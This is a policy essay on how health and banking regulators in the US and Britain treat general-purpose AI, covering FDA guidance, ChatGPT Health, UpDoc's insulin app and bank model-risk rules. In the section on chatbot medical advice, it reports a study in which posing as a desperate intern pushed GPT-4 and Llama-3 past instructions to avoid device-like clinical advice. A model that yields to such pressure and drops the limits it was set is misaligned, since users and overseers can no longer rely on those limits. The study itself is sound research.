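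The penalty was modest. The appendix repeats the analysis with a simpler index of breadth, much like the one Hsu and colleagues used for films. By a rough calculation from those estimates, an application drawing on a very wide spread of classes was six or seven percentage points less likely to succeed than a similar one drawing on a single class. Ferguson told Walsh (*Why Do Some Innovations Stick?*, 2017) that the effect was not "tremendous", but that breakthroughs are so rare that any obstacle to them is a concern.

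The researchers argued that a broad invention has to be better than a narrow one to win a patent, though examiners might also have rejected broad applications because those inventions were worse. They looked for evidence of the higher standard in how often later patents cited the granted ones. If examiners do hold broad inventions to a higher standard, those that win patents should be unusually good, and some of their later influence will come from this selection rather than from combining fields. Ferguson compared them to Black baseball players in the 1950s, who on average outperformed white players because they had to be better to reach the major leagues.

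To separate the effect of the approval process from that of the invention itself, the researchers needed a factor that changed an application's chance of approval but was unrelated to its quality. They used the workload of the unit that received it, adjusting for long-term trends and lasting differences between units to identify unexpectedly busy or quiet months. Applications that arrived in busy months were slightly less likely to be approved, although they looked no different from the others in breadth, number of inventors or citations to earlier work. Correcting for the approval process in this way reduced the estimated benefit of combining fields by about a third. Broad patents were still more influential in the main analysis, but their advantage was not statistically significant among applications that cited more than one class.

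Across 546,593 closed cases, broader applications also took longer to review, but the increase was about three-quarters smaller for inventions that combined technology classes no earlier patent had combined. Ferguson and Carnabuci attribute the delay to the difficulty of working out exactly what an invention contributes when it touches many fields. That work is easier if any examiner can see at once that the combination is new.

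A regulator assessing a general chatbot might have the same difficulty, because it would need to decide which of the model's many abilities the application covers before asking whether they are safe. Workload may also matter. In the busy months, extra work led to slightly fewer approvals at an office that has to rule on each application, whereas an overworked agency that chooses its own cases can simply open fewer. However, patent examiners judge whether an invention is new and inventive, and have no duty to find out whether it could hurt someone.

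### Medical devices with no predecessor

Stern's research on medical devices concerns safety more directly. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) compares the first device in a new product category with the devices that followed it. It uses the FDA's complete records of premarket approval, the process for the highest-risk devices, such as heart valves and implanted defibrillators. An earlier version (Stern 2014) covers approvals from 1977 to 2007 and compares each pioneer with the first rival to follow it.

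Pioneer devices spent 34%, or 7.2 months, longer in the approval process than followers, which implies roughly 28 months for a pioneer and 21 for a follower. Stern estimates that a delay of that length adds at least 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. Earlier research on drugs had instead found an advantage for the first to arrive.

The FDA's approval times for medical devices turned out to be largely unrelated to how new the technology was. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* gives the example of implanted defibrillators. From 1998, some modified models received a new product code, the FDA's label for a type of device, and still faced a delay even though the agency had been evaluating defibrillators for years. Stern told The Washington Diplomat, in *Too Slow or Too Sloppy*, that this pointed to "something more administrative"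 in how the agency classifies devices.

Published guidance seems to have sped up approvals considerably. In the 2014 version, approval times for later devices fell by about 40% on average after the FDA formally set out what an application should contain and how the agency would judge it. According to FDAnews, approvals came about 6.6 months sooner for drug-eluting stents (tubes that hold an artery open and release a drug), 5.5 months sooner for other stents placed in blood vessels, 4.9 months sooner for catheter ablation devices and 2.8 months sooner for heart valves.

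Some of that improvement may have come from experience. An agency tends to write guidance after it has handled a few devices of a given type, and by then its reviewers would probably be quicker anyway. The defibrillators are evidence against this explanation, since they were delayed despite long experience, but they are only one type of device. The data also include only devices that the FDA eventually approved, so they cannot show whether it turned down more pioneers or whether discouraged companies gave up.

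Each pioneer was the first product in a new category rather than one that spanned several, and the FDA had clear authority over all of them. The study is therefore better evidence about products without a settled standard than about products that straddle two fields, though a general chatbot has both problems. Stern did not judge how to weigh quicker approval against safety, and a longer review of an unfamiliar implant might well justify the extra seven months.

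The delay seems to affect who applies. Stern found that the share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that waiting is more expensive for a company with little money, although such firms may avoid new markets for other reasons.

### Four predictions for general-purpose AI

None of these studies looked at AI, so the following predictions are inferences from them. Some are much better supported than others.

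1. Regulators will tend to neglect general-purpose AI where a developer can launch it without permission. Nobody has to make a decision about such a product, and each agency can reasonably regard it as another agency's problem, as happened with swaps. This prediction relies heavily on one historical case, and there is already an exception in the Italian data protection authority, which acted against ChatGPT within months of its release. If other agencies have examined general chatbots as closely as single-purpose tools with similar risks, the prediction is wrong.

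2. Where a developer does need permission, regulators will tend to delay or refuse it. The patent and device studies support this with large samples, and both found longer reviews, although only the patent study could observe refusals. For general-purpose AI, the delay would fall mostly on companies that choose to declare a regulated purpose, such as the maker of a medical chatbot built on a foundation model. The extra time should also exceed what the product's risk would explain, or it is merely ordinary caution.

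3. Companies will describe their products in ways that put them in the lighter category. If the first two predictions are right, a company that avoids declaring a purpose saves both the wait and the cost of evidence. Rogers, in *Regulating the Innovators*, gives an idea of how strong this incentive can be. When the FDA moved types of medical device into a less demanding class, the number of companies entering the market for the first time rose by 600%. Those companies were responding to a change that the regulator had made, so Rogers' figure shows how much the category matters to them, not how often they choose their words to get a better one. The supplement makers are the clearer example of that. A careful description can also be perfectly honest, as when a note-taking tool really does nothing except take notes.

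4. Clear guidance will reduce the penalty. If reviewers are slow because they don't know what evidence to ask for, a published list should help them and the applicants alike. It may do less for general-purpose AI than it did for stents, because the FDA could write down what a good stent does, and nobody can write a similar list for a product with no fixed set of uses. Guidance on one use at a time, such as answering questions about symptoms, looks more feasible. It would also tell companies exactly which claims to avoid, so it could shorten reviews and encourage strategic descriptions at once.

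### Is it the law or the regulator?

One objection to comparing regulators with market audiences is that regulators must stay within their legal powers. A medical regulator may leave a general chatbot alone because its officials have correctly concluded that the statute doesn't cover it, not because they are confused or inattentive. In that case, research on how people perceive categories would not explain the decision.

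The FDA's history shows how much the law can matter. Until 1976 the agency had no general mandate to approve medical devices before they went on sale, and many reached patients without official review. Even attentive staff could not have required evidence without the legal authority to do so.

But statutes leave agencies some room, and agencies use it differently. Before the 1976 law, the FDA approved some medical devices through applications designed for new drugs, according to the National Academies. It stretched a category it controlled to cover products it thought needed checking. The CFTC did roughly the opposite with swaps. In the 1980s, it was unclear enough whether swaps legally counted as futures that the banks wanted a formal exemption, but the agency chose not to press its claim.

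The objection weakens the evidence of neglect much more than the evidence of penalty. Every applicant to the European Patent Office faces the same convention, and every maker of a high-risk device faces the same approval process, so differences in legal authority cannot explain why broad patents fail more often or why pioneers wait longer. With swaps, however, the law itself was uncertain, and the arms study did not involve regulators. The evidence therefore gives more support to the prediction that regulators will delay or refuse general-purpose AI than to the prediction that they will neglect it, even though neglect is the greater worry for the public.

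Legislatures may also contribute to the problem, because they draw the categories, usually around existing products, and can overlook something new as easily as an agency can. Congress was almost certainly not thinking of swaps when it separated commercial and investment banks in 1933. Such a gap is still a failure of attention, but by the legislature, so more effort by the agency will not close it. Congress left other gaps intentionally, as with dietary supplements after 1994 and swaps after 2000. Rules that assign mixed products to a lead agency can settle who is responsible, but only if at least one agency has the power to act.

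Telling a legal gap from inattention requires looking at powers that an agency already had. If a regulator can legally demand clinical evidence from a symptom checker but not from a general chatbot that makes no medical claims, the difference in treatment comes from the statute. But if the chatbot's developer advertises it for checking symptoms, the regulator has the same authority over both products. If the regulator still examines only the symptom checker, the cause must be the agency's budget, policy or habits of attention.

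## How do health regulators treat general-purpose chatbots?

The FDA has regulated medical software for decades, so health care is a good sector for distinguishing a gap in the law from a lack of attention. Since 1995 the agency has authorized about 1,450 devices that use AI, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Yet McCarty wrote in *OpenAI's GPT Health nudges AI closer to FDA regulatory divide* (2026) that generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, had "largely escaped" the agency's purview.

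### How software becomes a medical device

In American law, a product is a medical device if, among other possibilities, its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. The full definition, reproduced in the FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), does not depend on whether the product uses AI or on how many other things it can do.

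Congress narrowed the definition of a medical device in 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act. The act excludes software for running a health care facility, keeping patient records, displaying certain test results, or encouraging a healthy lifestyle in ways unrelated to disease. It also excludes some clinical decision support software, which helps with decisions about a patient's care.

A product that meets the definition may still avoid review. The FDA can exercise "enforcement discretion" by announcing that it does not intend to enforce the device rules against certain products, usually because it considers them low risk. It sorts devices into three classes by risk. Most AI devices are in the middle class and reach the market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. The riskiest devices need premarket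 approval, where Stern found that pioneers waited longer.

The FDA applies these tests to each function of a product, so a chatbot's breadth does not exempt it from regulation. The FDA could in principle review a chatbot's answers about chest pain and ignore its recipes, but both come from the same model through the same text box, and it is hard to say where the medical function begins. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) says that a model's ability to handle diverse tasks can make it difficult to confirm the limits of a device's intended use, and therefore to classify its risk. It also says that foundation models are generally not intended for use as devices, although another company may build a device on one.

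### The January 2026 guidance

In January 2026 the FDA updated two guidance documents on which products it regulates. Neither is legally binding, but companies use such documents to decide whether they need to apply to the FDA. The Congressional Research Service describes the updates as "somewhat deregulatory".

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions of the exclusion for decision support. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal such as a heart tracing. It must work from medical information, such as symptoms, a single laboratory result or a clinical guideline. It must support or provide recommendations to a health care professional without replacing their judgement. It must also let the professional check the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

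The guidance sets fairly loose limits on software that helps doctors with decisions they have time to think about. A program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble can fall outside the device rules even if it gives the doctor only one answer. The rules do cover a program that predicts a heart attack in the next 24 hours, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to check how it reached that prediction.

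A consumer chatbot that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers does not meet the condition about professionals. The FDA states that such software meets the definition of a device. So if a doctor and a patient put the same question to the same model, only the doctor's use could qualify for the exclusion. The distinction makes sense, since patients are usually less able to spot a bad answer. But the guidance also refers to older policies under which the agency does not enforce the rules against some patient software, so a product can be a device without anyone reviewing it.

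The other document, the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers products that promote a healthy lifestyle. The agency's device centre "does not intend to examine" low-risk wellness products, even to determine whether they are devices. It chose this policy because the products are low risk. Neglect, as the category research uses the word, means overlooking something because it belongs to nobody's specialty, so this policy doesn't qualify.

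Whether the policy applies depends largely on wording. A company may say that an app that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". If it claims that the app helps treat an anxiety disorder, the policy no longer applies. The policy also doesn't cover a product whose advertising, interface or functionality refers to specific diseases, prompts a particular clinical action or gives treatment guidance. A product may suggest seeing a professional about an unusual reading, provided it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

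Because "functionality" is on that list, the policy covers what a product does as well as what its maker claims. The test for low risk is less suited to a chatbot. It depends on whether the product is invasive, is implanted, or involves a technology, such as a laser, that could endanger people without specific controls. The guidance gives sunlamps, implants and blood sampling as examples of high risk. Bad advice could arguably count under the last criterion, but the test was evidently written with physical injury in mind.

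There are tens of thousands of mental health apps. According to the FDA, most of those commercially available are consumer wellness apps that it has neither reviewed nor authorized. By November 2025, the agency had authorized fewer than twenty digital devices for mental health, and none of them used AI.

### Is ChatGPT Health a device?

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. Users can upload their health records and get help understanding test results, preparing for appointments and exploring wellness strategies. In its announcement, OpenAI says the product supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

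Most of the exclusions fit the product poorly. The exclusion for decision support does not apply, because the product advises patients. The exclusion for displaying test results might cover showing a user a cholesterol figure, but probably not explaining what the figure means for that user. Advice on sleep and exercise could count as general wellness, but a useful explanation of a blood test will often name a disease, which takes a product outside the wellness policy. OpenAI's position therefore depends mainly on its statement of what the product is for.

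*Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*, an article by two student writers at the Petrie-Flom Center, a Harvard health law centre, argues that the maker's own description does not settle whether a chatbot is a medical device, because the American test of objective intent lets the FDA look past it. OpenAI has acknowledged that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. Under this argument, if the company does not stop them from seeking a diagnosis, that design choice is evidence of intent. The FDA has authority if even one function meets the definition of a medical device.

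The argument is weakest where it infers intent from missing safeguards. A medical encyclopedia does nothing to stop readers from diagnosing themselves, yet nobody concludes that its publisher intended it as a medical device. The article's point about personalization is stronger. WebMD, a medical information site, gives every reader the same page on chest pain, whereas ChatGPT Health can adapt its answer to a user's records. An answer tailored in this way looks much more like the patient-specific recommendation that the FDA's guidance treats as a device function.

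The article also argues that the FDA should be obliged to act, but such an obligation would be hard to enforce. In *Heckler v. Chaney*, a 1985 case about the FDA, the Supreme Court held that courts should generally presume they cannot review an agency's decision not to take enforcement action. If ChatGPT Health is a device, the FDA has the power to regulate it but is not required to use that power.

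In Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Poses New Regulatory Questions for FDA, Medical Industry*, a commentator named Atkins said he could not see ChatGPT itself ever coming under the FDA because medicine is not its intended use, though he could imagine the agency regulating a similar product sold to clinicians for diagnosis. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce likewise asked the agency not to use "device" for tools outside the statutory definition.

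There is also a practical case for this view. If discussing a disease were enough to make software a device, search engines might qualify, and developers would have good reason to make their chatbots refuse medical questions. Those refusals would probably do the most harm to people who cannot easily see a doctor.

This defence is persuasive for an ordinary chatbot that sometimes gets a question about a rash, but less so for a product with "Health" in its name that invites people to upload their medical records. Awkwardly, this distinction means that a company that gives health questions a separate space, perhaps with better privacy and more careful answers, makes itself easier to regulate than a competitor that answers the same questions in its main chat window.

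### What chatbots tell people who ask

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested how reliably a general model can keep to decision support that the FDA does not regulate as a medical device, in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025). They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 instructions based on the FDA's criteria for such support, then asked for help with clinical scenarios involving either preventive care or emergencies.

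Both models kept within the criteria on preventive care. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice in all of its responses and Llama-3 did so in about half. Some of that advice, such as giving aspirin, was suitable for a bystander, but some required a trained clinician. The researchers also often got device-like advice when they posed as a desperate intern who needed a specific answer.

This is evidence against the idea that developers can keep a model outside the FDA's jurisdiction by instructing it to stay out. Developers have since replaced the models used in the experiment, and the FDA has become more tolerant of software that offers a single recommendation. But the FDA still treats software that supports urgent decisions as a medical device, so the responses to emergencies would probably still count as device output. The researchers classified the kind of advice the models gave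 and did not assess whether it was safe.

Two studies from 2026 looked at safety. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases written by clinicians, each varied in 16 ways, for a total of 960 responses. Its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it told some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, to seek care within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent when the description included a friend or relative who played down the symptoms.

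These were written cases, chosen partly for their difficulty, so the 52% is not an estimate of how often real users get bad advice. A patient might ask a follow-up question or go to hospital anyway.

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 participants in Britain descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56%. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 35% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 45%, no better than the control group.

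Much of the problem arose in the conversation, where participants left out details the model needed or did not take up a correct suggestion among several. A regulator that tested only the model would have missed this. The models were older, and newer ones may well ask better questions. Neither study compared chatbots with dedicated symptom checkers, so the studies show that the risk deserves attention but not that general products are more dangerous than specialized ones.

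### UpDoc's insulin calculator

UpDoc, a company in California, makes a specialized app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. A health care provider first sets the treatment plan, including the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then reports glucose readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app gives instructions based on the plan.

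The FDA received the application on 29 September 2025 and cleared the app 85 days later, on 23 December, according to its *510(k) Premarket Notification* database. UpDoc did not announce the clearance until 25 June 2026. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that UpDoc described the app as the first software medical device to use large language models that deal directly with patients.

Other accounts disagree. Two weeks before the announcement, the Congressional Research Service wrote that the FDA did not appear to have authorized any device that used generative AI. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, wrote after August that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way.

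The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc does not use the terms "language model" or "artificial intelligence". It describes a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service". Any later change to the app must keep the insulin dosing "deterministic", so that the same information always produces the same dose.

In *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed*, Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices authorized, compares that summary with UpDoc's patent. It concludes that a language model conducts the conversation and a fixed protocol works out the dose. A patent describes what a product might do, so it is weaker evidence of what the FDA reviewed. Still, this reading would explain the conflicting accounts. The FDA seems to have cleared a device containing a language model without authorizing the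 model to make any medical decision.

UpDoc's category may help explain why the FDA cleared it quickly. The agency classified the app as a drug dose calculator, under a regulation originally written for lung function calculators, and compared it with d-Nav, an older insulin management system. The FDA therefore had an obvious precedent for the dose calculation, though not for the conversation.

The review also had limits. UpDoc supplied software documentation, including risk analysis and test results, along with studies of whether patients and professionals could use the app safely. The summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and does not describe any separate test of how the conversational part handles confusing messages. The company also agreed a plan for changes it may make without a new application. The listed changes include adding insulin products or languages, but not replacing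 the language model.

UpDoc came under review because it declared a medical purpose. Most of the published review concerns the calculator and its users, with little visible attention to the general-purpose component. That is still more review than a general chatbot gets. Someone with diabetes can ask ChatGPT how much insulin to take without a doctor's plan or a maximum dose to limit the answer, and the FDA will not have examined how it responds.

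### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA held advisory committee meetings on generative AI in November 2024 and November 2025, and on 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper has no legal force and changes no policy. It is neither draft nor final guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new powers from Congress to adopt its ideas.

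*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) starts by measuring risk on two axes. The first is how independently the software acts. Its four levels are giving non-directive information, directing someone to act, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output.

Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the FDA's examples. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low. Telling someone with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives advice. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

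The FDA would not treat an instruction as less directive because a chatbot added "talk to your doctor." It might rank advice to patients as riskier than the same advice to professionals. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* that the FDA would also consider how a conversation develops, since a chatbot may start with general information and gradually begin telling the user what to do. The FDA would also consider it a failure if a chatbot sent every user to hospital.

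The agency is considering a competency assessment to test these products before release. According to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices*, the assessment is "inspired, at a high level, by how human clinicians are evaluated and credentialed". Medical schools cannot test students on every patient they might meet, so they test a range of abilities and then watch the students work. A device would similarly undergo standardized tests, followed by some confirmation that it performs well in clinical use.

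The standardized tests could cover ten areas, including recognizing an emergency, staying within the product's scope when a user tries to push it further, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses, and working equally well for people with different accents or levels of literacy. For the clinical part, a company could run the device on past patient data, run it silently alongside real care, use actors as patients, have clinicians judge its answers, or conduct a full prospective study. The company would have to test the finished product that users get, not the foundation model alone. Bean and colleagues' results make the tests with actors look particularly useful.

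This approach is promising because nobody can list everything a good general-purpose AI product should do, but regulators could ask whether it has the abilities that its medical uses require. Lenz is more sceptical. She thinks the new terms mostly describe testing that device makers already do, and that the FDA has skipped the earlier question of how a maker should write the requirements that the pass marks are based on.

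The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. A company might repeat the standardized tests periodically, have clinicians review samples of real conversations and watch for declining performance. Innolitics strongly favours this trade, partly because it would let companies earn revenue before paying for much of the evidence. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that the monitoring may require new legal authority. The trade also carries the risk that patients would be the first to discover a fault.

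Monitoring a medical product is harder when another company controls its foundation model, because that company's updates may change how the product behaves even if its maker changed nothing. Katten's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI* notes that makers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own. The paper invites suggestions on how they could detect such changes, for instance through contracts that require notice or technical controls.

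It also suggests a confidential "Foundation Model Device Master File". A developer could give the FDA information on a model's architecture, the origins of its training data, its known failures in health care and the developer's commitments to give notice of updates. With the developer's permission, makers of medical products could then refer to the file in their applications without seeing its contents. This would help supply the documentation that the MHRA has complained is missing. Submitting the file would not authorize the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

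The scheme would be voluntary, and the FDA recognizes that developers have limited incentive to disclose. A developer with many medical customers might take part to keep them, but one that earns most of its money from general subscriptions has less reason to, even if millions of its users ask about their health.

The FDA's framework does not help decide whether a particular function is a device, as the law firm Covington (2026) observes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. This is the most important question for general chatbots, and the framework applies only after someone has answered it. A company whose chatbot has no declared medical purpose can conclude from the two axes that its product would rank as high risk and still have nothing to submit.

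The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments, and Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that the FDA plans to develop a policy. That may take a while, since Covington notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but important guidance followed only years later. Until then, individual decisions such as the one on UpDoc will be the main precedents.

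### Britain's narrower test

The MHRA has reached much the same practical result, although its legal test gives the maker more control because it relies on how the maker presents the product. OpenAI's statement about diagnosis and treatment would therefore probably carry more weight in Britain than in the United States. It would not be conclusive, because a product called "Health" that offers to explain test results could be close to implying a medical claim.

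The FDA has less excuse than the MHRA for leaving consumer chatbots alone, because it can consider design and actual use and has stated that software giving recommendations to patients is a device. If only the wording of the statute mattered, the FDA might be expected to have intervened more. The outcomes are similar, which suggests that policy and limited capacity also matter. However, two agencies are a very small sample, and they are not independent, since medical device regulators discuss software with each other through an international forum.

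To learn about the technology, the MHRA has tried out language-model products with their makers in its AI Airlock programme, while the FDA has relied more on advisory meetings and written comments. Both methods mainly reach companies that already accept that they make medical devices, and may reveal little about what people ask general chatbots at home.

### How the predictions fare

Health care gives the most support to the third of the four predictions about regulators and general-purpose AI, that companies will describe their products in ways that put them in a more lightly regulated category. OpenAI says its product that interprets medical records is not for diagnosis or treatment, and most mental health apps are marketed as wellness products. The FDA has published examples of suitable phrases. Some of these descriptions are no doubt sincere, and an app that only tracks sleep does belong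 in the wellness category. But companies clearly know they have much to gain from choosing the right words.

The first prediction was that regulators would neglect products that developers can launch without permission, and the outcome matches it. ChatGPT Health reached the public without the review that UpDoc needed for a narrower product under a doctor's control. The explanation from category research fits less well, because the FDA has spent two years holding meetings and publishing papers on generative AI and has not overlooked it. The agency has mostly chosen not to use powers that it may well have, partly to avoid burdening products it regards as low risk. The reason makes little difference to a patient who gets a bad answer about chest pain, but it matters for the remedy, because drawing an agency's attention to a gap will not help if the agency already knows about it.

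There is little evidence of the penalty described in the second prediction. UpDoc got through FDA review in under three months, and in March 2026 the FDA gave a patient-facing generative AI product from RecovryAI a "breakthrough" designation, which is meant to speed up development and review. But these are successes, and the public record does not show how many companies withdrew or never applied. UpDoc also gave the FDA a familiar calculator to assess, and a product whose language model chose the dose might wait much longer.

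Nobody can yet judge the fourth prediction, that clear guidance will reduce the penalty, because the FDA has not written guidance for generative devices. But the expected side effect has appeared, because companies can now tell from the 2026 wellness guidance which claims to leave out.

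## How do financial regulators treat general-purpose models?

General-purpose AI can influence people's money when a bank uses it or when a customer uses a chatbot on their phone. Officials already inspect banks, but a financial regulator may have no power over the chatbot. American bank regulators had to deal with the first case in 2026. In Britain, a review for the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, examined the second.

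### How banks check their models

Bankers used the word "model" long before chatbots existed, usually to mean a formula that turns data into a number, such as the chance that a borrower will default. The number can be wrong because the formula is flawed or because someone used a sound formula for the wrong job, and a bank that relies on it can lose money. Bankers call this danger model risk, and they call the work of controlling it model risk management.

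Before a bank uses a new credit-scoring model, it typically writes down what the model is for, tests it on loans that its developers did not use to build it, and has independent staff look for faults. Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with what borrowers actually do. If the model predicts that 2% of a group will default and 5% do, the bank should adjust or replace it.

The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk management in April 2011. The third federal bank regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a memo by the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, compares the 2011 guidance with its successor. The 2011 definition of a model covered many ordinary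 quantitative tools. The agencies wanted banks to review each model at least once a year and to keep the reviewers independent, for instance by tying their pay to the quality of their reviews. A bank's board or its delegates had to approve the bank's model risk policies annually. If a bank bought a model from a vendor, the agencies expected it to obtain evidence of how the vendor had developed the model, validate the model independently and plan for a disruption in the vendor's service.

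None of this was formally binding, but the agencies referred so often to "supervisory expectations" that banks could not be sure what would happen if they did something else.

A foundation model fits this procedure badly. The procedure starts from a model's purpose, and a foundation model has no particular purpose. A bank can count how often a credit model correctly predicted whether a borrower would default, but it has no equivalent count for a foundation model's summaries of customers' complaints. The bank also often rents the foundation model from a company that doesn't share its code or training data.

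Goodwin's *OCC report signals AI governance guidance is on the horizon* (2026) describes a report in which the OCC listed a lack of explainability and unsettled validation methods among the difficulties with advanced AI. The agency still thought banks might expand their use of generative AI and agentic AI (which carries out tasks such as making a payment) for material financial decisions.

Some in the industry thought the 2011 guidance was slowing banks down. In comments to the White House's science office, the Consumer Bankers Association (CBA, 2025), a trade group, argued that clarifying the guidance would reduce barriers to adopting AI, though it considered the document an effective foundation. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article in American Banker, also argues that applying the guidance rigidly to large language models created uncertainty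 and delayed careful projects. Neither source measures the delay, and banks have an interest in lighter supervision.

### The April 2026 guidance

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with a less prescriptive text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new definition covers only "complex" quantitative methods and leaves out simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules. The agencies expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They no longer set a timetable for reviews, and how closely a bank should check a model now depends on the model's purpose and how much of the bank's business relies on its output.

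A bank can depart from the guidance without drawing supervisory criticism, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to a breach of the law or to "unsafe or unsound practices", a broad term in American banking law for conduct that endangers a bank.

In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", but other kinds of AI remain covered. In the same footnote, they tell banks to rely on their existing risk management and governance when choosing controls for anything outside the guidance. A bank that gives its call centre a chatbot should therefore still decide who is responsible for it, what it may do and how staff will catch its mistakes. Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers conclude that generative tools are still subject to supervision, because they must meet the same general expectations as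 the rest of a bank.

The exclusion depends on the technology, not on how many things the model can do. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with two systems, a conventional machine-learning model and a language model. The guidance applies only to the conventional one, even though both do the same job and could carry the same risk. The agencies will not enforce the guidance for either system, so the difference in scrutiny is smaller than it seems. Many everyday uses of a language model, such as drafting a letter to a customer, would have been hard to fit into the old guidance anyway, because its 2011 definition, like the 2026 one, covers methods that produce quantitative estimates.

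The bank regulators decided to put off dealing with generative AI, much as the CFTC decided not to regulate most swaps, but they kept their general powers over the banks that use it. The exclusion is not neglect in the sense used in the category research, since officials can hardly have overlooked a technology that they wrote a footnote about.

### A gap or a sensible pause?

The American Banker article argues that the exclusion leaves a gap. It accepts that the 2011 framework did not suit generative AI and that the OCC was right to remove it, but objects that the agencies put nothing in its place. Examiners will still ask how a bank tests and monitors its language models, and the bank has to work out for itself what a good answer would be.

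The paper raises particular concerns about agents. Under the 2011 guidance, a bank could name an owner and an independent validator for each model. When several agents work in sequence, one agent's output becomes the next one's input, so an error can spread through the whole process before anyone notices it. It is then much harder to say who should have stopped it.

Others see the exclusion as a reasonable response to fast-moving technology. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, thinks the regulators are signalling that definitive guidance is impractical while the technology is changing this fast, and adds that banks must address the risks anyway. Harker (2026), in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, argues that examiners already have tools they can use. The American Bankers Association, another trade group, welcomed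 the new guidance for giving banks room to innovate responsibly.

The history of the 2011 guidance gives this side some support. It stayed in force for 15 years with little revision, so detailed rules for language models written in April 2026 could also have stayed in force long after the technology changed. But a pause is easier to defend if regulators use it to learn. In April, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) promised that the three agencies would "in the near future" issue a request for information, a formal invitation for public comment, on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI. Quartz (2026) still described the request as a plan in June, and the agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December.

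In the CFPB's 2021 notice *Agencies seek wide range of views*, five federal agencies asked the public how financial institutions used AI, how they controlled it and whether clarification would help.

### What examiners did in the meantime

By June, bank examiners had begun asking about AI during routine examinations, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026), which cites Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that in September the umbrella group for state bank regulators published questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may use. State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) cites six people familiar with the matter who said that banking regulators were stepping up efforts to contain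 AI risks.

On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses an executive order's new term for the technologies previously called artificial intelligence, not machines that surpass humans. In the framework, the OCC (2026) explains that the April guidance still covers conventional models and that the new document is more applicable to generative and agentic ones. The gap for national banks therefore lasted less than seven months.

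The OCC's framework has 16 components, beginning with purpose. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarizes what a bank may record before it puts a system into use, including what the system is and is not supposed to do, who may use it, which data it can reach, what actions it can take and when a person has to step in. This is a practical way to handle a model with no purpose of its own, because the bank supplies one for each use.

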